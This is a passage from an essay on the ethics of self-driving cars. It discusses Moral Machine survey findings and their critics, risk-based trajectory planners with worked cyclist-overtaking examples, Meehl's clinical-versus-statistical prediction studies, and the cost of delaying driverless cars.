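- Southern: Latin America, together with France and some places under French influence.

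The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also favoured women and fit people more strongly, but their preference for humans over pets was weaker. All three clusters favoured pedestrians and people crossing legally to about the same extent. Some countries' results come from little more than 100 people and others' from hundreds of thousands, so the placement of countries with few respondents is less certain. Even so, a manufacturer that wanted to follow local opinion might have to program its cars to give less weight to youth in Pakistan than in Peru.

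### Who answered, and with what options

The website's visitors selected themselves. Of the roughly 586,000 who gave usable demographic details, 27% were women, and most users were college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. Rigley (2022), in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, summarises Hubert Etienne's objections that the voters were unusually tech-savvy and that nobody can check whether their clicks reflected what they sincerely thought right.

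Awad and colleagues accept that the sample is unrepresentative and advise policymakers not to treat the results as the final word. They also reweighted the American answers to match the population's gender, age, income and education. Every effect kept its direction and rank except the small preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. This is reassuring about those four traits, but reweighting on them cannot correct for any other differences between people who chose to take part and those who did not.

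Bigman and Gray (2020) raise a more damaging objection in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, that visitors to the website could not say that a car should ignore age or gender. They put simpler versions of the questions to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched the two populations. Some participants had to choose between two groups, as on the website, and 87.7% of them would save women over men. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% of them did. About 80% wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Equality was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people over fewer.

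In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine team pointed out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third, which was equal treatment. A car that treats children and the elderly equally could just as accurately be described as killing them indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had already tested a version in which the third option mentioned killing. In that study, 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender, but support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half the questions.

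The team also had unpublished answers from 585,531 visitors who, after making their choices, set a slider for each attribute to show how much it should matter. The middle of the slider meant equality and was the most common setting for gender, fitness and status, although visitors had favoured executives over homeless people in the scenarios. For age, equality was not the most common setting, and the answers clearly leaned towards the young. But each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier choices, which may have encouraged people to repeat them.

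Under both methods, people want cars to save more lives, and equality is the most common wish for gender, fitness and status. The results differ on age, and the German code forbids cars to discriminate by age at all. Other changes to the questions also affect the results, as Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023) found in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* when they added time pressure and an option outside the usual two.

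### From what people prefer to what is right

Visitors to the Moral Machine could see that a character was a doctor, an executive or homeless. The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques points out in *Why the moral machine is a monster* that a car cannot see this, because some cancer researchers dress like homeless people and some murderers wear expensive suits. She adds that status would be morally irrelevant even if a car could detect it. She also says that people who see little else about the characters will fall back on their biases, and the visitors did rank criminals below dogs.

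Awad and colleagues concede much of this. They assumed that the car recognised everyone perfectly and knew exactly who would die, an assumption they call technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. They also say they do not endorse valuing some people above others. The objection is a good reason to ignore the results on social status. It applies less to the results on the number of people and on crossing against a red light, since a car can at least estimate how many people are in the road and whether they are crossing legally.

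The Moral Machine measured what people prefer, which may not be what is right. Etienne argues that adding up uninformed opinions does not produce reasoned knowledge, and he objects to later proposals to let cars decide by a kind of vote based on such data. Awad and colleagues make the weaker claim that officials need not follow public opinion, but that if they refuse to favour children, they will have to explain why and should expect a backlash the first time a car kills a child in a dilemma. Keeling agrees that a rule needs broad public acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough, because the public might accept an immoral rule.

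Jaques's main objection is that an algorithm is a policy, while a trolley case is about what one person should do once. Swerving away from a child and into an old man might seem defensible in a single emergency. But if every car followed that rule, she argues, children could run about safely in a supermarket car park and old people could hardly go there. This is exaggerated, since a car moving at parking speed can usually stop, but the general point is sound. If cars always swerved onto the pavement to spare pedestrians in the road, everyone would have a reason to walk in the road.

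Jaques would rather find ways to avoid the choice, such as guardrails, better crossings and clear sightlines. For the few cases that remain, she suggests that the right rule might leave the outcome to chance, because deciding the winners and losers in advance seems unfair. This random choice troubled Lin, and a manufacturer would still have to program it.

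## The view that driving ethics is about risk, not dilemmas

If an algorithm is a policy, as Jaques argues, it applies on every journey and not only in emergencies. Some philosophers and engineers conclude that driving ethics is mainly about risk distribution, which is how a decision divides the chance and severity of harm among the people it affects, and that crash dilemmas are the wrong place to start. A car that never meets such a dilemma still decides many times an hour how much danger to put other people in, for example when it sets its speed past a school gate or its distance behind a motorcyclist.

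### Three differences from the trolley problem

Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, imagine a driverless car carrying five passengers when a heavy truck suddenly leaves its lane and heads straight for them. The car calculates that all five will die unless it swerves onto the pavement, where it will kill an elderly pedestrian. Nyholm and Smids argue that planning for such a crash differs from the trolley problem in three important ways.

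Trolley cases differ from automated driving in who decides and when. Somebody standing at a trolley switch decides alone, within seconds, and may consider little except how many people are on each track. Engineers, lawyers, manufacturers and members of the public can work out the car's response to the truck in advance, take into account anything they think matters, and revise it later. Nyholm and Smids suggest that this might change which moral principle is appropriate. Minimising the expected number of deaths seems easier to defend as a plan than as a standard for judging what a driver did in an emergency.

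Even a group with plenty of time has to agree on something. If its members disagree about whether the car should hit the pedestrian, a simplified case may help them find out why. The difference between such a group and the bystander in a trolley case counts more against copying a verdict about the bystander into a car's software than against using simplified cases to understand a disagreement. Keeling, for one, does not propose copying the verdict this way.

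Trolley problems also differ from real crashes in how they treat responsibility. Students who hear about the footbridge often ask whether they would go to jail for pushing the man, and Nyholm says philosophy teachers usually tell them to set the law aside. People can't set the law aside after a real crash. When a Google car collided with a bus in 2016, the company accepted part of the responsibility and promised to improve how its software predicts what buses do. Tesla denied all responsibility for the death of the driver whose car hit a white truck that year. People planning for crashes therefore have to consider who will be responsible for them, as well as what the car should do.

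Frances Kamm and Antti Kauppinen add that people on the road, unlike those on the trolley tracks, are often not equally innocent. It may be fair for a truck driver who was texting to bear more of the danger than someone who was driving carefully.

Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, reply that philosophers can include such matters in a thought experiment. One could restate the truck case, specify who would be liable for each outcome, and ask whether the answer changes. Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White draw on Foot's and Thomson's early papers to distinguish people already involved in a dangerous situation from people who are not. The pedestrian on the pavement is uninvolved, which may be a reason to spare him even if more people die.

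The third difference is that trolley cases specify what will happen, whereas a car can only estimate it. The car may recognise the type of truck and know its empty weight, but it cannot weigh the load. The truck driver might steer back into her lane or brake half a second before the impact. The passengers' chances depend on their health and their seat belts, and the pedestrian might step out of the way. Nyholm and Smids think many people would reject a swerve that was certain to kill the pedestrian, but might accept one with a 1% chance of killing him if it saved the five passengers.

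Basl and Behrends answer that a trolley case can include probabilities too, such as a switch with an 80% chance of working. Nyholm and Smids call the difference between risks and known outcomes categorical, but it looks smaller from the manufacturer's position. If its cars make this swerve 1,000 times, each time with a 1% chance of killing a pedestrian, the manufacturer should expect about ten deaths. It knows roughly how many people its rule will kill, but not who they are. The German commission thought this ignorance could help justify a general rule for reducing injuries, though the manufacturer should still expect about ten deaths.

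Nyholm and Smids still think manufacturers should plan how cars respond to unavoidable crashes, because failing to do so would mean knowingly giving up a responsibility to control what happens in traffic.

### Risk in ordinary driving

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, made similar criticisms in his 2016 paper *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*. Risk management involves considering how likely each possible harm is and how bad it would be. This works for any manoeuvre, including the great majority that end with nobody hurt. Johannes Himmelreich's 2018 paper, *Never Mind the Trolley*, also turns to mundane driving situations.

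Ordinary driving matters because there is so much of it. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars overtakes cyclists 100 million times a year, and leaving a little more room cuts the chance of a fatal collision each time from three in ten million to two in ten million. Nobody would notice the improvement in a single manoeuvre, but it would save ten lives a year, which might well be more than a perfect rule for crash dilemmas would save.

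*Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) summarises a related complaint from the legal scholar Barbara Fried. In a trolley case, an individual makes a one-off decision whose consequences are known and almost immediate, and has no opportunity to extend the reasoning to a larger and more varied set of cases. A manufacturer is an institution whose decisions apply to millions of varied cases, so it has to trade off risks over the long run.

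In one puzzle, the only lifeboat can reach either five people or one. The novelist Dorothy Allison thought the only proper question was why nobody had provided more lifeboats. The equivalent question about a crash dilemma might be why the car was travelling too fast to stop.

These arguments are convincing about where most of the harm is likely to be, but talking about risk does not remove the hard moral question. On a narrow road, giving the cyclist extra room brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. Somebody still has to decide how much danger to a passenger is acceptable to protect the cyclist. Rahwan's example of a car's position in its lane raises the same question. Krügel and a co-author study what they call a "continuous trolley problem", which replaces the choice between victims with a choice about the probability of accidents.

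### How such a car chooses what to do

Roff (2018) argues in *The folly of trolleys* that the trolley comparison also misleads people about how driverless cars work. She expected the cars to use something like a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for making a series of decisions without complete information.

In a POMDP, the car always has incomplete information about the state of the world. It has a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the possible states, and a policy, which assigns an action to each belief. After each action, it takes new sensor readings, updates the belief and uses the policy to select the next action. The best policy has the highest expected reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less.

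Suppose a self-driving car estimates a 2% chance that a parked van is hiding a child. It slows down a little, which adds a second or two to the trip and gives its sensors a better view. If a child appears, the estimate jumps to nearly 100%, and the car is already going slowly enough to stop. The car makes several small decisions under uncertainty and never chooses between two known outcomes.

Roff also doubts that engineers could teach a car to handle dilemmas. A learning system needs many attempts, and she mentions researchers who let a drone crash more than 11,500 times to teach it to navigate. Engineers would have to put the car through hundreds or thousands of simulated dilemmas and specify the right answer to each, although philosophers have not agreed on the answers.

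The missing answers are a problem for Roff's model too, because engineers still have to decide how bad each outcome is when they define the reward. Roff accepts this and wants people to question engineers about the objectives they choose. But a series of sensible decisions can still leave the car with a truck in front and a pedestrian to the side, and the reward function will then favour one option.

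Basl and Behrends also think machine learning is the best reason to be wary of trolley cases, but their argument leaves more room for moral philosophy. They imagine two programmers arguing about training data. One wants to use only data from typical driving, because the car will hardly ever be in an unavoidable crash. The other wants half the data to consist of such crashes, because it is so important that the car handles them correctly. The first programmer replies that this could make the car worse at ordinary driving and even cause more crashes.

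Both programmers might believe that the car should save as many lives as possible, and they could have tested this principle on the original trolley case. If the first programmer is right about the effects of training, the principle implies that they should leave the dilemmas out. Their car might then occasionally veer into five people instead of one, but fewer people would die overall. Basl and Behrends conclude that trolley cases can help test the principles that designers follow, but do not directly show how a car should behave in a crash that resembles a trolley case.

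Roff's guess about the technology may not hold for every car. Some newer driving systems learn largely by copying human drivers. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* proposes that such cars learn to drive as if they had phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom. A car trained by copying may leave cyclists about as much room as the drivers it copied did, so choosing those drivers is also an ethical decision.

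### How often dilemmas happen

Engineers usually object that dilemmas hardly ever happen. In *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018), Iagnemma, who later became head of the driverless-car company Motional, explained why. In a real trolley problem, a driver must see a collision coming early enough to consider other paths, the only other path must lead to another fatal collision, and the driver must still have time to take that path. He considers this combination "vanishingly unlikely". He thinks it is even less likely for a driverless car, because a car that reacts quickly enough to choose between victims could usually avoid them or at least slow down.

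Julian De Freitas and his co-authors similarly argue that a car could rarely recognise a dilemma and act on it. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020) concludes that arguments based on these cases are too contrived to inform engineering or policy. In *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, De Freitas, Censi and colleagues propose testing the cars' practical common sense instead. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) argues that using dilemmas as benchmarks for ethical AI is also a mistake. Like Jaques, Axios doubts that a car could detect personal details, in *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs* (2019).

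Himmelreich and Rebecca Davnall have more technical objections. Himmelreich argues that a car going too fast to avoid a crash is also going too fast for a meaningful choice about whom to hit. Davnall, in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues from vehicle dynamics that the best response in all such cases is an emergency stop.

A rough calculation shows the appeal of Davnall's answer. A car travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road needs about 12 metres to stop once it is braking hard. If a pedestrian is eight metres away, a car that brakes in a straight line will hit her at about 29 km/h, whereas one that swerves onto the pavement without braking will hit anyone there at close to 50 km/h. The car could brake and steer together, but tyres have limited grip, and steering leaves less of it for braking.

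This argument is strong when a working car has an obstacle ahead. It does not cover the Moral Machine's scenarios, in which the brakes have failed. It is also much less convincing when a truck is coming the other way, since the truck may hit the car even after the car has stopped. "Always brake" is also an answer to the dilemma, and is close to Lawlor's rule. A manufacturer that adopts "always brake" has decided, for example, not to swerve into one person to spare five.

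Some people in the industry still deny that there is a problem. In August 2026, David Twohig, an expert who had worked for the driverless-taxi company Waymo, dismissed the trolley problem as a myth in Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*. He maintained that, in theory, a driverless car could not end up unable to prevent an accident. The French motoring site responded "Vraiment ?" ("Really?"), and its doubt seems fair, because a car waiting at a red light with traffic on every side cannot prevent a truck from hitting it from behind. The claim would be more plausible if it covered only accidents that the driverless car caused.

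The claim that dilemmas are rare rests on arguments like Iagnemma's, not on a count of real cases. Iagnemma observes that trolley-like collisions never appear in the news or in court judgments, but the Moral Machine's creators noted that real dilemmas can go unreported. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, used American crash reports from 2021 to 2024, among other data, and found that perception and classification errors accounted for a relatively large share of reported accidents. This evidence is weak, partly because the paper is careless with facts (it misdates the Uber crash), and it does not measure how often a car had to choose between victims.

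The official investigation of the Uber crash found that the car's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg about six seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown, and never produced a reasonable plan to avoid her. The car needed a good rule for driving when it did not know what was in front of it, which is the kind of rule that people who focus on risk want.

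Even so, the rarity of dilemmas justifies putting little effort into them, but not going without a policy. Airlines train their crews to land on water, although very few pilots ever have to do it. A short rule like Lawlor's would be enough, provided it does not make ordinary driving worse.

### How a risk-based planner works

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned the risk view into open-source software. A journal published their paper in 2023. Their planner repeats four steps for as long as the car is moving:

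1. It generates many possible trajectories and estimates the risk that each would create for every road user nearby.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity. One that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, such as a dangerous overtaking manoeuvre, goes into a lower level, and the car may use it only if nothing better is available.
3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the highest available level. The cost normally covers risk, comfort and progress towards the destination, but if no trajectory is fully valid, only risk counts.
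4. The car follows the trajectory with the lowest cost for one time step, and the planner starts again.

The risk to a person is R = p × H, where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would do. To estimate p, a neural network predicts a spread of possible positions around each road user's most likely path, and the planner calculates how likely the car is to collide with them. The planner repeats this for each moment of the trajectory and keeps the highest value of p × H.

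Harm runs from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the greatest possible harm), and Geisslinger and colleagues base it on the probability of a serious injury in American crash records. The main ingredient is Δv, the sudden change in a person's velocity. In a collision between A and B, with masses m and speeds v, and an angle α between their directions of travel, the change for A is:

Δv_A = m_B ÷ (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

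Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a cyclist crossing its path at 5 metres per second. The cyclist and her bicycle weigh 90 kg together. Her velocity changes by about 10.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6, so she is much more likely to be seriously injured than the car's occupants. The model also takes into account where the impact occurs and whether a person is inside a vehicle. It deliberately ignores age and gender.

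The planner then combines four principles to compare the risks:

| Principle | What the planner calculates | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | J_B: the average of everyone's risks | The smallest total risk |
| Equality | J_E: the average difference in risk between each pair of people | Similar risks for everyone |
| Maximin | J_M: the greatest possible harm to anyone, raised to a power γ of at least 1 | Avoiding the worst injury, however unlikely it is |
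| Responsibility | J_R: each person's risk multiplied by their share of responsibility, r, then added up | Giving less weight to risks that people create themselves |

The total cost of risk is w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R, where each w is a weight that says how much a principle matters. (The preprint prints J_B again in the last term, but its text makes clear that this should be J_R.)

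A cyclist who rides through a red light would have a higher value of r, so the planner would give less weight to her risk. Drivers of cars and trucks always have a small share of responsibility because their vehicles bring more danger to the road. The value of r must stay below 1, since otherwise the car would ignore that person's risk. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that responsibility is hard to judge, because a pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or fleeing danger.

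### Passing a cyclist

An invented example shows how the principles can conflict. A car is about to overtake a cyclist on a road with a concrete barrier down the middle. Line A passes close to the cyclist. Line B gives her more room but takes the car close to the barrier. Hitting the cyclist would cause her a harm of 0.8 and leave the car's one passenger unhurt, while hitting the barrier would cause the passenger a harm of 0.3.

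| | Line A | Line B | Better line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to the cyclist | 0.010 × 0.8 = 0.0080 | 0.004 × 0.8 = 0.0032 | |
| Expected harm to the passenger | 0.002 × 0.3 = 0.0006 | 0.020 × 0.3 = 0.0060 | |
| Total | 0.0086 | 0.0092 | A |
| Expected harm to the worst-off person | 0.0080 | 0.0060 | B |
| Difference between the two people | 0.0074 | 0.0028 | B |

A car that minimises total harm takes line A and leaves the cyclist with about 93% of the risk. A car that protects the worst-off person takes line B, because the passenger's risk of 0.0060, the highest on that line, is lower than the cyclist's 0.0080 on line A. A car that equalises risk also takes line B. More crash data could not settle which car is right, since all three use the same figures.

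Each principle has a weakness. Minimizing total risk allows the car to put nearly all the danger on one person for a tiny overall gain. Equalizing risk alone would mean choosing a third line on which both people faced a risk of 0.0090, even though both would be safer on line B. Protecting the worst-off could impose a large extra risk on several people to reduce one person's risk slightly. These weaknesses are a good reason to combine the principles, as Geisslinger and colleagues do, but somebody then has to choose how much weight to give each one.

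Their maximin principle does not help with this choice. It is based on the greatest possible harm, regardless of probability, and that harm is 0.8 on both lines because the car might hit the cyclist on either. The test in the table uses expected harm instead.

If neither person is responsible for the danger, the decision depends on the weights for total risk and equality. Line A has an average risk of 0.0043 and line B has 0.0046, so A is better on risk by 0.0003. B is better on equality by 0.0046. The planner will choose line A only if the weight for total risk is more than about 15 times the weight for equality, so with equal weights it will choose line B.

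Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their own tests but do not recommend any particular weights. They want society to agree on them, and they suggest that countries or even individual users might want different ones. Letting owners choose seems unwise, because many people in Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys preferred a car that protected its passengers. Nyholm and Smids also warn that cars with different settings would coordinate less well with each other, which would make the roads less safe.

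### Testing the planners

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and compared it with a "selfish" planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks each planner created for each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish one, but it created much less risk for other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

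The crash results were less clear. There were few simulated crashes, and the total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers also left the responsibility principle out of the test because the simulated road users did not react to the car. The results suggest that a planner can shift risk away from vulnerable people with little added risk to its passengers, but they do not show that it would prevent injuries on a real road.

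Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticise this planner for estimating everyone's risk from the car's own point of view. For example, a driverless car may overtake a slower car through the slower car's blind spot and pull in ahead. The driverless car has tracked the other car and calculates that the manoeuvre is safe, but the other driver may not know that it is there. They also cite a published comment that some of Geisslinger and colleagues' principles can directly oppose each other. The cyclist example shows such a conflict, although any method that takes several moral considerations seriously will sometimes have to trade one off against another.

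Their own planner estimates how well other road users can predict the car's movements. It can minimise the risk from the car's perspective (egoistic), from the other road users' perspectives (altruistic), or from both (collective), while also trying to keep the car on its route and at its intended speed. In one merging scenario, the car using the collective planner sped up and took a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict its path, but slowed down and waited for a wider gap when they were less certain.

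Tolksdorf and colleagues tested the three versions in 683 simulated scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one increased the risk to the driverless car by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic version had the highest overall risk because it put its own car in so much danger. As in the earlier study, the other vehicles did not react to the car. The researchers set other drivers' uncertainty by hand because models for estimating it are still at an early stage.

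The collective version gives equal weight to the risk to the people in the car and the risk to everyone else. With one cyclist and one passenger, this means minimising the total risk. If both lines were equally quick, the same calculation would therefore favour line A, which passes close to the cyclist.

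## The view that machines should be judged against the humans they replace

The simulations of risk-based planners compared one planner with another. Anyone deciding whether to allow such cars on the road also needs to know how much danger a human driver would have created on the same journey.

### The argument

The comparative argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Somebody or something will make the decision.
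2. If a machine does not make it, a person usually will.
3. A fault is a reason against using the machine only if the person would do less badly.
4. So a verdict on the machine needs a comparison with the person.

The email filter in the earlier example loses some genuine messages, but fewer than a busy assistant would. Those losses are a reason to improve the filter, but not to go back to the assistant.

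Jaques denies the first premise for some cases, preferring to build guardrails because a well-designed road can remove the need to decide whom a car should hit. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) quotes Angelina Wang and colleagues, who similarly object that predicting which court defendants are risky does not help anyone discover better interventions. The second premise fails when the realistic alternative is a better machine or a train. For example, knowing that two robotaxi companies both outperform human drivers does little to help a city choose between them.

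Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reject the third premise when it comes to transparency, because they think we may demand more of it from algorithms than from people. Anyone who thinks machines must do more than outperform humans rejects the premise more broadly. Recht objects more to the use of averages than to comparing machines with people.

### Experts against formulas

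Researchers were making such comparisons long before computers were common. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts or formulas better predict what people will do. He considered only questions with a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. An expert makes a clinical prediction informally, in his head, while a statistical prediction comes from a fixed rule or a table of past cases.

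The earliest study Meehl found was by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who in 1928 listed 21 facts about men paroled from three Illinois prisons, such as their age and crime, and counted how many were favourable for each man. In another study, by Sarbin, a clerk predicted the first-term grades of 162 university students from their school rank and one aptitude score. The counsellors who made the same predictions had both numbers, several more test scores, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. A third study, by Wittman, used a scale of 30 ratings to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy.

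| Prediction | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Parole: correct when predicting success | 76% | 85% and 80% (two psychiatrists) |
| Parole: correct when predicting failure | 69% | 30% and 51% |
| Grades of male students (correlation) | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Grades of female students (correlation) | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Result of electroshock therapy: correct | 81% | 45% |

The parole and grade figures come from passages of Meehl's book in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The last row averages results for 343 patients from Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996).

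The psychiatrists predicted success better than Burgess's count, but they had set aside an unknown number of men as doubtful, while the count covered everyone. Recht gives different figures for the count, 86% and 51%, which would make it at least as good as either psychiatrist on both measures. The electroshock result is the most striking because many of the 30 ratings were the kind of impressions psychiatrists form anyway, such as whether a patient had an "oral-erotic" character. Adding up these impressions by rule worked much better than weighing them by intuition.

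Meehl found between 16 and 20 usable studies, and in all but one the statistical predictions were about as good as the experts' or better. Grove and Meehl later decided that the exception should have counted as a tie. Meehl was cautious about generalising, since nearly all the studies concerned reoffending, recovery from serious mental illness or success in training.

Grove, Zald and colleagues later combined 136 studies of health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas won 64 studies and experts won 8, where a win required a gap at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The other 64 were roughly tied. The researchers left out comparisons in which experts could skip the hard cases, and in most of the remaining studies the experts had more information than the formula.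 The experts' experience made little difference, and the eight studies they won had nothing obvious in common. In a 2006 meta-analysis that Recht summarises, 52% of 48 predictions favoured statistics and 10% favoured experts.

Experts seldom beat formulas in the 136 studies, but nearly half were ties, so it is less safe to say that formulas usually won. Grove and Meehl would choose the formula in a tie because it generally costs less. They also reject the suggestion that professionals can simply use both methods, because when the two disagree about a patient, somebody has to decide which to follow. In one of Meehl's studies, counsellors who knew the formula's prediction before making their own tended to do worse than the formula, although the result was only borderline significant.

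### Whether averages rig the contest

Recht accepts these findings but thinks the method of scoring nearly guarantees them. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files, and 70 of them will keep to their parole. If we score predictions by the share that are correct, the best policy is to predict success for all 100, which is right 70 times. A psychiatrist might instead use his intuition to predict which 70 will succeed and which 30 will fail. If his intuition is unrelated to the outcome, he will be right only about 58 times, since 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

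Let q be the share of people with a given file for whom the outcome occurs. Once we choose a scoring rule and decide to average the scores, the best prediction for everyone with that file depends only on q. For example, a common rule penalizes a forecast p by (p − y)², where y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. The average penalty is smallest when p equals q, so the best forecast is the past rate, provided the future resembles the past. Recht calls this "metrical determinism" because the choice of metric determines which method is best.

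An expert may notice something missing from the file. In Meehl's example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Meehl agreed that a person could spot this, but he wanted to record how often experts are right when they claim to have found an exception. Recht points out that this again judges experts by averages. He adds that doctors and judges often consider benefits that no score includes, and that the person affected by a decision cares more about their own case than about the average.

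Meehl's findings are not trivial, even though the mathematics shows that an expert cannot beat a formula that has the right rates if both have the same data. Burgess's count was crude, and most experts in the later studies had extra information, so they could have won. Recht is more convincing about the limits of the findings. They apply to questions with a few possible answers and data that a machine can read, and formulas become less accurate as the population changes. Some medical risk scores stay the same for decades although they become unreliable within years, so a formula that beat doctors when it was new may not beat them now. Meehl never wanted to replace clinicians altogether.

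### Noise and bias

Experts do badly partly because they are inconsistent. In another study that Meehl reviewed, skilled judges rated features of interviews with clients, and a crude formula based on their ratings predicted the clients' progress fairly well. When three of these judges predicted progress directly from the same interviews, they did no better than chance and did not agree with one another.

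Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise* defines noise as unwanted variation between people judging the same case, and bias as the error their judgements share on average. If we measure total error as the average squared mistake, it equals bias squared plus noise squared.

Suppose five insurance assessors estimate the cost of repairing the same car at £900, £1,000, £1,100, £1,200 and £1,300, and the true cost is £1,000. Their average is £100 too high, so bias contributes 100² = 10,000 to their mean squared error. The spread around their average contributes another 20,000, for a total of 30,000. A formula that always gave £1,100 for this car would be as biased as the assessors, but its mean squared error would be 10,000.

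A fixed formula always gives the same answer to the same data, so it has no noise of this kind. A language model may have some, because it can give different answers to the same question. But a consistent formula also repeats its mistakes. If it wrongly rejects people with gaps in their employment, it will reject them at every office that uses it, whereas a more lenient official might have accepted them.

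Supporters of the comparative view reply that an algorithm's bias is at least easier to find. A bank can run the same application through its software twice, changing only the applicant's name, whereas a loan officer would probably notice the trick. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that algorithmic bias is also usually easier to correct. They mention passport software that rejected a photo of an Asian man because it misclassified his eyes as closed. Developers can address this fault by training the software on more varied faces. Human prejudice often survives contrary evidence. But the researchers concede that adding more people to the data will not help if the data record years of discriminatory policing.

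Measuring an algorithm's bias can also be hard. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that standard measures are unreliable for small groups, such as older women from one ethnic minority. If software approves 10 out of 20 such applicants, the margin of error on its 50% approval rate is about 22 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for 2,000 applicants. With so few applicants, an apparent bias could easily be chance, and a real one could go unnoticed. A loan officer who sees only a few such applicants a year is even harder to assess, so the comparison still favours the algorithm. But someone needs access to the software and a reason to check it, and a company that profits from a biased system may not want to look.

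### The cost of waiting

When a machine would replace a person, delaying the machine leaves the decision to the person. Suppose 1,000 people die on a country's roads each year, and driverless cars that are 10% safer than human drivers could take over a fifth of the miles. Those miles now account for 200 deaths a year, and the cars would prevent 20 of them. A five-year delay would therefore result in about 100 more deaths.

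The calculation assumes that the cars could immediately replace human drivers for a fifth of the miles, that human driving would not improve during the five years, and that the replaced miles are as dangerous as average. If the cars mostly replaced careful drivers on safe roads, those miles might account for only 150 deaths a year with humans driving. Cars 10% safer than the national average would cause 180, so introducing them would add 30 deaths a year. The calculation also assumes that people would not travel more. If cheap rides increased the driverless miles by about 11%, the extra deaths would offset all the lives saved, although passengers would have gained some trips they wanted.

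RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a more elaborate model by its researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. They examined 500 scenarios that varied how quickly people adopt driverless cars, how quickly the cars improve, and how much people drive. Introducing the cars early saved more lives in the short term in most scenarios, and in the long term in all of them.

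In one scenario, Americans can buy driverless cars from 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of all miles driven by 2060. By 2070 they have saved about 1.1 million lives. In the other scenario, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

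The 2020 launch did not happen, so these figures are useful only for comparing the two policies. Much of the difference comes from the assumption that cars improve faster when they drive more miles on real roads. If a company could improve its software just as quickly through simulation, waiting would lead to fewer extra deaths. Kalra's husband was president of the driverless-vehicle company Nuro and had worked on Google's cars. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the report.

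Public anger could reverse the result. Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash, even one involving a relatively safe car, might stop the industry and lead to the greatest loss of life of all. In the simple example, suppose that cars available after five years would be 50% safer than human drivers and save 100 lives a year. If a scandal over an early launch delayed these cars by one year, the delay would cancel out the 100 lives saved by not waiting. Kalra thought the right time to launch was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", but noted that there was no accepted method for establishing that a car had reached either level.

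### Driverless cars as a public health measure

Jonathan Slotkin, an American neurosurgeon, is the best-known advocate of treating driverless cars as a medical advance. He told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that Americans accept a planeload of people dying on the roads every day, and that they would have "declared war" on a disease that killed as many. In a New York Times essay quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, he compared the cars to a drug that works so well in a trial that it would be unethical to keep giving patients a placebo.

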